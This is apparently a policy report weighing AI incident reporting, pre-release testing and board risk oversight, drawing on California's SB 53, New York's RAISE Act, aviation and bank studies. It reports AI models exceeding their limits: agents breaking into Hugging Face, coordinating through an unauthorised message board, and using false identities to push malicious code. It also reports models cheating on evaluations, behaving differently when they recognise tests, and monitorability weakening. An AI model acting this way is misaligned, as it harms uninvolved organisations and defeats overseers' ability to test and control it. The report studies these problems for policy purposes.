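In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of how hospitals handled cases of patient harm. Reviewers had found 293 cases in the records of a sample of older patients in the government's Medicare programme, and they then asked the hospitals what had been done about each one.

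| Stage | Cases | Share of all harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harmed | 293 | 100% |
| Staff reported it | 40 | 14% |
| Hospital investigated | 28 | 10% |
| Hospital changed a policy or practice | 5 | 2% |

The last figure makes reporting look worse than it is, because some harm is unavoidable and one good change can prevent many later cases. Still, the process failed mostly at the first step, when staff did not report events. They most often failed to report an event because they had not thought of it as something to report, so a faster form or a larger database would not have helped much.

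Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. Hospitals collected too many reports, investigated too few, and took a rising number of reports as a sign of success. He argued that aviation's approach was valuable because skilled people investigated the most revealing events and made sure someone acted on the findings.

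A 2015 review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey found some evidence that incident reporting had changed hospital procedures but little that it had made patients safer. Reporting may still help, since few studies could have detected such an effect. But an AI developer cannot cite hospitals as proof that an incident log is worth keeping.

Making reports compulsory doesn't guarantee that people file them. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best when the reporter also wants to fix the risk, or when the law offers protection in return.

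### Which AI incidents the law covers

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from one of the catastrophic risks the law defines. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

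New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act repeats California's wording on deception and has a similar rule for emergencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. Deadlines in the EU Code of Practice vary with the severity of the incident, as CSIS notes.

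| | Main deadline | Urgent or varying deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 24 hours for the same kind of risk |
| EU Code | Depends on the harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

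New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it runs from the developer's own determination that an incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's runs from discovery of the incident. A company that needs three weeks to work out what happened could therefore miss California's deadline and meet New York's. It might also tell California that it had not discovered an incident until its investigation ended.

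SB 53 requires little in the report itself. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but the law does not require the cause or the repair. A developer can complete the form quickly once it understands the event, but another developer could not learn much from the report. Reports under the EU Code cover more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the cause.

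SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers. The law also defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. The definition in the whistleblower chapter includes theft of model weights that damages only property, while the one in the reporting rules covers such theft only if it causes death or injury, or if the damage reaches catastrophic scale.

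Legislators elsewhere have struggled to define which incidents must be reported. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) notes that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and that it doesn't require companies to report incidents that aren't serious. Most near misses therefore remain in the companies' own records, if they are recorded at all.

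There is a reasonable case for starting with a narrow definition. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Governor Newsom commissioned, warn that broad criteria in other fields have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones. They recommend beginning with a small set of harms, reviewing the reports often and then widening the criteria. This works only if the initial set covers the incidents likely to happen first.

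### What companies disclosed in 2026

California's initial set of reportable incidents did not cover OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, which did not trigger the law either.

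On 30 September OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Some notices concerned models that had bypassed an organisation's security, and others concerned models that might have disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website. Such notices are useful even if no catastrophe occurs, because a company that knows about a break-in can change its passwords and fix the vulnerability.

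It is not yet possible to say how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the state's first anonymized yearly summary is not due until 2027. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

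OpenAI has proposed widening the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. The word "could" means the requirement would cover some near misses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports an expert's view that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. Any such obstacle would come mainly from the proposed monitoring and security requirements, since filling in a report takes little work. Legislators could widen the duty to report without adopting all of those requirements.

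### How a record can be used against its author

Anything a developer writes down may later become evidence in a lawsuit. In August 2026, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve every document relevant to the Hugging Face attack and suggested that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's practices under California's Unfair Competition Law.

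Lawsuits like these are a legitimate way to hold a company responsible, but they change its lawyers' advice. Suppose writing up a near miss costs $100 in staff time and saves $5,000 in expected repairs. If the entry has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding $10 million to a settlement, its expected legal cost is $10,000, and the company is better off not writing it. Society would still gain about $4,900 from the entry, because the settlement only transfers money from the company to someone else. The risk of liability can therefore make a log that is no-regret for society a net loss for the developer.

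Lawsuits can encourage good record-keeping too, because a developer with poor records would find it harder to answer the charges. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also complained that OpenAI had failed to give details of dozens of other incidents. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products were, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Nobody has measured whether the lawsuits of 2026 have made engineers' records more or less candid.

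Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and found that incident reporting systems meant for both learning and punishment are rare because the two purposes call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need separate systems. SB 53 does not separate them. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it gives companies no immunity for what they report, and the attorney general can pass the reports on to other agencies. The European Commission gives companies slightly more reassurance by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts this will hold in practice.

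AI developers' employees have no equivalent of ASRS. The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely on volunteers, and Wei and Heim find that these collections lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from an event. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make other employees cautious about discussing incidents with outsiders. A protected channel would give employees a clear rule to follow.

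### Tired reporters and overloaded readers

People stop reporting carefully when they must describe the same event several times or never hear what happened to their reports. A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe may soon have to describe one incident on three forms with different definitions and deadlines. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining such reporting processes to avoid fatigue. SB 53 partly allows for this, since California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted.

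A broad definition of a reportable incident can also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If an office's reviewers had 4,500 working hours a year between them, they could spend 15 hours on each of 300 reports. With 50,000 reports, they would have a little over five minutes for each and would probably miss the few that matter.

Reviewing reports can also become expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the federal system for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits would probably be much larger. That system covers companies across all of the country's critical infrastructure, so an office dealing with a handful of AI developers should cost far less.

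Reports can also help attackers. A useful account of how a model escaped its test environment explains which defences failed, so a thief who stole reports from several developers would learn about weaknesses across the industry. SB 53 lets the state leave security details out of its yearly summary. A neutral body would need similar protection, and it could delay its warnings until the affected companies had fixed the fault.

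### Which versions pass

An internal log is probably no-regret for society. It helps engineers fix outages, data leaks and agents that delete files even if AI risks turn out to be small, and it may preserve the first signs of a dangerous model if they turn out to be severe. This assumes that the company keeps entries short, gives a named person the time and authority to order repairs, and does not punish engineers for what they write. Otherwise the log could resemble the hospital systems, in which staff reported one case of harm in seven. The judgment also relies on ordinary software practice and an assumed break-even figure, because nobody has measured how much such logs save AI developers. A developer could easily test it by counting how many entries lead to a repair and how often the same fault returns.

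The log is no-regret for the developer only if the legal risk is small. Legislators could reduce that risk by barring courts from using near-miss entries as evidence of fault, while leaving companies liable for any harm they cause. However, this protection could make it harder for a victim to prove negligence.

Confidential reporting to a neutral body is low-regret. Even if severe risks turn out to be small, developers could warn one another about security holes and faulty tools, as United could not warn TWA. But the body needs staff and secure computers whether or not the reports are useful, and confidential reporting is harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so a report without a name is hard to trace, whereas so few companies train frontier models that a detailed account of an incident may identify the company at once. Those companies are also rivals,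 so each has a reason to read the others' reports and contribute few of its own. The case would be much stronger if people who report had legal protection, as they do in aviation, or if the body also accepted reports from the businesses that use the models, which are numerous and see different faults. Members of Congress have proposed bills on voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and does not regulate AI companies.

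Mandatory reporting as SB 53 defines it is also low-regret, but mainly because it requires so little. Developers have nothing to report in most years, and the state gains almost nothing if the risk is small. A somewhat wider duty would have a better balance of benefits and burdens. It would cover serious break-ins and escapes even if nobody is hurt, and require the developer to warn the affected organisations and report the cause once it is known. Warning victims is useful in every scenario, which could bring this version close to no-regret.

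A duty to report every fault to an office that can also impose penalties would fail the test. If AI risk turned out to be small, the duty would produce thousands of trivial reports and discourage engineers from writing candid ones. Losing those candid reports would matter even more if the risk turned out to be severe.

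## Testing models before release

Testing a model before release lets engineers look for faults while they can still retrain it, strengthen its safeguards or keep it from customers. The earlier table of invented figures treated testing as a single low-regret option, but testing can mean anything from a day of automated checks to waiting for a government's permission, and the gains and losses differ widely.

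### What testers look for, and when

Capability tests measure what a model could help someone do, such as break into a network or make a biological weapon. Safeguard tests measure how easily a user can get round the protections against such misuse. Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody is misusing it, for example whether it breaks the rules to finish a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs all three kinds of test. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

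Developers test their own models too, and some invite outsiders to do so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, announced in November 2026, covers biological threats, hacking, safeguards and agent safety. It also includes a report by METR, an independent evaluator, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

A model can do damage before release, because the developer's own staff may already be using it to write code or run experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before a model is used inside the company. A developer that tests only just before release leaves its own computers, and anything connected to them, exposed until then.

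Testers can only check for dangers that someone has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a model that passes every test may still be open to misuse that nobody tested for.

### Results that change a decision

A test is worth paying for only if its result can change a decision, so its value depends partly on whether managers act on the result. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault, and that repairing the fault would prevent $50 million of harm, net of the repair cost. If the developer always acts on the result, the test is worth $5 million on average, for a net gain of $3 million. If managers under pressure to launch act on only one such result in three, its average value falls to about $1.7 million, which is less than it cost. The test breaks even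 if they act on 40% of such results.

Managers do sometimes hold back a model after testing. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026) reports that tests had revealed worrying autonomous behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

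Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model. He said the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

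Both accounts come from the companies, and outsiders can't tell how much harm the delays prevented. Amodei also hoped the example would push rivals towards similar practices, so the test results may not have been the only reason for his company's delay. Still, each company gave up weeks of sales, which is better evidence that it takes test results seriously than a promise would be.

Testing can also lead to repairs without a long delay. AISI's staff look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI had been working with the companies on their safeguards, though the companies might have made some of the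 improvements anyway. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

### What a test costs

The staff time can be modest. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in six days at OpenAI's offices. If they worked eight hours a day, their 144 hours would cost about $29,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. This excludes preparation, writing and OpenAI's staff time, but even ten times as much would be trivial for a frontier developer.

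Computing costs more when testers have to review a model's work in bulk. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in a session) for signs that its own models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a simple first scan that picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. If each review cost ten cents, which is a guess, the second stage would have cost $920,000. This was a search for past incidents rather than a routine test, but it shows how filtering can keep such costs down.

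Checking the results also takes time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, such as by searching the internet for the answer to a hacking exercise. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score. This slows them down, and in the worst case they have to discard the result. AISI adds that fast release cycles could leave outside evaluators too little time for such checks.

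For the developer, delay is usually by far the largest cost of testing. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, a six-week delay postpones about $115 million of revenue. Twenty people testing full time for those six weeks would cost less than $1 million. In a market where rivals release models every few months, some of the postponed revenue will be lost because customers will have switched to a rival.

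When customers move to a rival, the developer loses money that the rival gains. Society instead loses whatever people would have done with the better model during those six weeks, and the research that the developer's staff would have done faster. If every developer has to wait equally long, each loses fewer customers, but the loss to users is the same.

### How much outsiders need to see

Companies have reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone with ordinary customer access can use a model's answers to train a copy of it or to extract training data. An auditor who sees the model's internal calculations could learn or leak much more.

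To find out how much an auditor gains from closer access, researchers trained small neural networks to play the auditor. They varied how far each network could see into the model under test, how many questions it could ask, and its size, which represented computing power. Then they looked for different combinations that gave equally good audits. If shallow access with many questions works as well as deep access with few, a company that wants to protect its secrets can offer the auditor more questions instead of deeper access.

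| Audit task | Models tested | What helped the auditor most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and computing power |
| Detecting answers that a developer has swapped for others | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | A first look inside, with modest help from questions and computing power |

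More computing power continued to help auditors catch kinds of lies they had not trained on, but deeper access did not always help. Developers therefore need not give everyone full access, but an auditor who sees only a model's answers will be at a disadvantage in catching deception. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with only customer access did not.

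The experiments were very unlike a real audit. Most of the models were tiny, the four language models were much smaller than frontier ones, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. The rates at which access, questions and computing power substitute for one another may be quite different for a model like Mythos 5.2.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for reporting how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. They consider this level the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess the company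 as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Besides catastrophic risks, the proposed auditors would examine errors such as buggy code and false medical information, the theft of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. These problems matter even if the risk of catastrophe is small, so outside audits have some value even to people who doubt that AI could cause a disaster. The wider scope also makes audits more expensive, and Brundage and colleagues give no measured cost for an audit at any level. Several contributors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably gain work from the plan.

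Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and a reassessment after each major change. Auditors may also lack independence, since a company that pays for an audit can favour auditors who are easy to please. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would create a public body to supervise them.

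### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. This makes it difficult for developers to learn how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. The experts disagreed about whether controlled scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and so about how far developers can rely on them when deciding whether to release a model.

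Monitoring does not fully make up for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several of the properties that let people and programs monitor a model are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something. If that reasoning reveals less, a test that finds no problems is less informative.

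False reassurance does harm when it leads a company to relax its precautions. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 are dangerous, and each dangerous model released to the public causes one unit of harm. An extra safeguard, such as limiting who may use the model, halves that harm.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No test, safeguard on every model | 10 | 5 |
| Test that catches 8 in 10, no safeguard after a pass | 2 | 2 |
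| Test that catches 2 in 10, no safeguard after a pass | 8 | 8 |
| Test that catches 2 in 10, safeguard on every model | 8 | 4 |

The weak test reduces harm from 5 to 4 if the developer keeps its safeguard, but it is worse than no test if the developer removes the safeguard when a model passes. A company can therefore start tightening its precautions after bad results long before it has good reason to loosen them after good ones.

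It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's internal signs of recognising a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

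A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one artificial task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

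Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score. Peralice's added sentence also hinted at the test's purpose, so the two findings may be compatible.

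A model that correctly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore look safer than it is, while one that guesses wrongly may look more dangerous than it is, which could lead its developer to delay a harmless product. Hsu and Arnesen studied agents meeting obstacles in long tasks, so their result gives little reassurance about a model that deliberately hides what it can do, but it is evidence against assuming that every good score is false.

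### Tests that caused harm

Testers often turn off a model's customer-facing safeguards and give it an aggressive task to learn how dangerous it could be. In 2026, several such tests extended beyond the test environment.

OpenAI's models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems in July. According to Mousicos's *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another had not yet been released. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, and OpenAI admitted responsibility nearly a week later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that the agents had coordinated the attack through a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

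The news led Anthropic to check its own records, and it eventually found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's environment had a live connection by mistake. Anthropic's first search missed one case from January, which it did not find until August. The company notified everyone affected.

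AISI also had an accident, during a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, the model used false identities to press a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer did not accept it. AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

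A supporter of testing would be partly right to reply that the models had these tendencies anyway, and that it was better to learn of them in July than after millions of people had access. But the testers created some of the danger themselves by removing protections that would have been in place after release. The harm also fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part, and cleaning up a break-in takes money and time whether or not AI ever causes a catastrophe.

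### Three replies

The obvious remedy is better containment. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work about two months after disclosing the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while tests run and changes to the tests themselves. These precautions make the tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a test without it may understate what a model could help them do.

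Containment also fails if nobody notices a breach. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the laboratories moved quickly to lock down their test environments but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Anthropic took seven months to find its January case, which supports her argument. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, Sabin (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

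Outside checks would help with detection if the outsiders can see enough. The three investigators at OpenAI had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". They will see more than a visitor would, but people who depend on a company for their access may hesitate to embarrass it. Combining a few embedded evaluators with a larger number of independent ones who have less access would offset some of the weaknesses of each group.

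Developers can also test throughout development instead of once at the end. Early tests on a weaker version of a model are less dangerous to run, and faults are easier to fix before they hold up a launch. Anthropic plans to experiment with a two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to train later ones, which would give testers time to catch a fault before it spreads to the next model. Repeated testing costs more, though, and developers who keep training a model to pass the same tests will make those tests less informative, so they need to keep some tests aside.

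### Quick checks, outside tests or official approval

In the summer of 2026, the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published plans for independent testing of frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that they also agreed that a single body should set standards and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. Amodei went furthest, calling for a federal agency that could block a release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. As with OpenAI's request to widen SB 53, their support may come partly from the obstacles that such rules create for competitors.

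The next table compares three versions, using invented figures in the same arbitrary units as before. Each version includes the ones to its left, so outside tests are added to internal ones.

| Benefit or cost to society per release | Quick internal tests | Outside tests, no power to block | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults repaired | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Staff, computing and access | −1 | −2 | −3 |
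| Delay | 0 | −2 | −9 |
| **Net benefit if risk is small** | **1** | **−1** | **−8** |
| Severe harm prevented | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| **Net benefit if risk is severe** | **11** | **29** | **47** |

With these figures, outside tests are worth adding to internal ones if the chance of a severe future is above 10%, and approval is worth adding to both only if that chance is above 28%. Approval is the minimax-regret choice, as the long halt was in the earlier table.

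Quick internal tests are no-regret if the developer runs them where a model cannot reach anyone else's systems and does not remove other safeguards because a model has passed. The first condition matters because the tests' margin in a small-risk future is only 1, and an accident that caused a larger loss on average would outweigh it. The second matters because if the removed safeguards would have prevented more than 11 units of severe harm, the tests would do net damage in the future where they matter most. Developers rarely have an ordinary business reason to skip such tests altogether, but they are tempted to shorten them before a launch.

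Outside tests are low-regret when the testers can't block a release. They may take slightly more resources than they are worth if risks are small, but they find things that a developer has missed or would rather not look for. However, they depend on the developer's consent. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that in September 2026 both companies were preparing to withhold new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. AISI was still publishing findings from its pre-release tests in December, so the companies had not shut it out altogether. A legal right of access would make the tests more dependable and still let the developer decide whether to release.

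Requiring government approval before release is generally neither no-regret nor low-regret. It can stop a reckless company from releasing a model, which no voluntary arrangement can do. But if risks are small, users wait for every model while officials repeat tests that find little. If models can recognise those tests, the agency may also approve models based on falsely reassuring results, and companies and customers would probably relax more after a government's approval than after a developer's own.

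Approval could become low-regret if the agency had to decide quickly. If a deadline cut the loss from delay from 9 to 2, approval would lose only 1 unit in a small-risk future. The agency would need enough expert staff to meet the deadline, and the rule would have to cover only the few most capable models. The rule would also have to apply before a developer uses a model widely in-house, and set conditions for testing it. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been released, so a licence that took effect only on release would not yet have covered it.

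## Board oversight of risk

A test that finds a dangerous fault does no good if managers release the model anyway. The managers' pay and reputations may depend on the launch, and the directors who could overrule them mostly work part-time and rely on them for information. Board oversight of risk is a set of arrangements for getting bad news to the directors and giving them the power to act on it. Banks and other listed companies have used such arrangements for years, so there is evidence on how well they work.

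### Four arrangements

A board risk committee is a small group of directors who examine the company's main dangers in more detail than the full board has time for. Its members can ask why a test was shortened or who decided that a safeguard was good enough. The committee becomes a formality if they don't understand the subject, or if they see only what managers prepare for them.

A chief risk officer is the executive who manages risk across the company. The officer needs direct access to the board committee that oversees risk, because a chief executive who relays the officer's reports may leave out the worst news. The officer also needs enough staff and standing to challenge a product team, or the post is a formality.

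Internal audit is a team that checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board instead of to management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2023) explains that a chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that account. At an AI company, auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett thinks this is necessary because a pause in development would be extremely expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could also receive warnings from whistleblowers. But senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

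Directors also need the power to stop a release. Without it, they can only advise the chief executive or dismiss them, and dismissal is much more drastic than delaying one model. The power is of little use, though, if managers bring the decision to the board the evening before a launch.

Many companies combine these roles in a system called the three lines of defence. Researchers and product teams manage the risks they create, risk and legal teams advise and challenge them, and internal audit checks both. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), an earlier article, Schuett recommends the system to AI companies but finds no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of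 unaudited ones, though their perceptions may be wrong.

### Banks in the financial crisis

Some large American banks came through 2007 and 2008 much better than others. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether risk management helped explain the difference. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets, and gave each one a yearly score for the strength and independence of its risk management. According to their 2010 draft, they looked at whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with other executives', whether the directors overseeing risk had worked in banking, and how often those directors met.

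The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the crisis, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. In the draft, which used slightly different data and measures, when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk fell by 0.62 standard deviations, a large change.

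From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher oversight scores also earned more on their assets, although the link was strongest in the crisis. Their shares did no better in ordinary years. Strong oversight does not seem to have made banks less profitable, which is mildly encouraging for adopting similar practices even if AI risks turn out to be small.

But careful companies tend to choose stronger oversight. A cautious bank may avoid risky mortgages and also pay its risk officer well, in which case a reckless bank would gain nothing by copying the salary. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 scored lower on risk controls than other banks for the next decade, which suggests that a bank's culture shapes both its risks and its controls. The bias can also run the other way, if banks in dangerous lines of business hire better risk managers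 because they need them.

Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a culture that never changes, but not for a bank that, after a scare, sells its risky assets and promotes its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli used further statistical methods to allow for this and concluded that it could not explain the whole result. They also say that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

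### When the law requires a committee

A better test is a law that imposes oversight on companies that had not chosen it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee by July 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, 2024) compares banks that Dodd-Frank forced to change their risk oversight with large banks that already complied, before and after the change. It also compares forced banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it that had no risk committee. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers' own summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 versions of the analysis, covering five measures of risk.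 Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and showed no clear change in the other 83%.

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce a significant fall in about 2.5% of versions, so there is no sign of a benefit. The increases are harder to dismiss, and directors who trust their oversight may allow the bank to take more risk. However, the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so they are far from 120 separate pieces of evidence. The data end in 2018, and there was no crisis like that of 2008 in the years after the law. If committees mainly prevent rare disasters, this study could have missed the effect.

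*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a committee. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law had lower risk, especially when its members had expertise in risk. Their tail risk was lower, but their share prices were more volatile from day to day. Interviews with committee chairs suggested that the committees question managers and do more than approve their proposals, though chairs are not neutral judges of this. The chairs also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time.

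*Risk governance*, another study of American banks, is more favourable. It links better performance to "risk appetite" practices, in which directors decide how much risk the bank may take. Banks adopted these practices after regulators intervened, but the link may still arise because careful banks both adopt such practices and perform better.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured influence through indicators such as an officer's pay and the directors' experience, whereas Dodd-Frank could require a committee but could not make executives listen to it. The bank evidence gives little reason to expect that a law requiring every frontier developer to have a risk committee would do more than create committees, unless the members have expertise and independent information.

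### The price of checking controls

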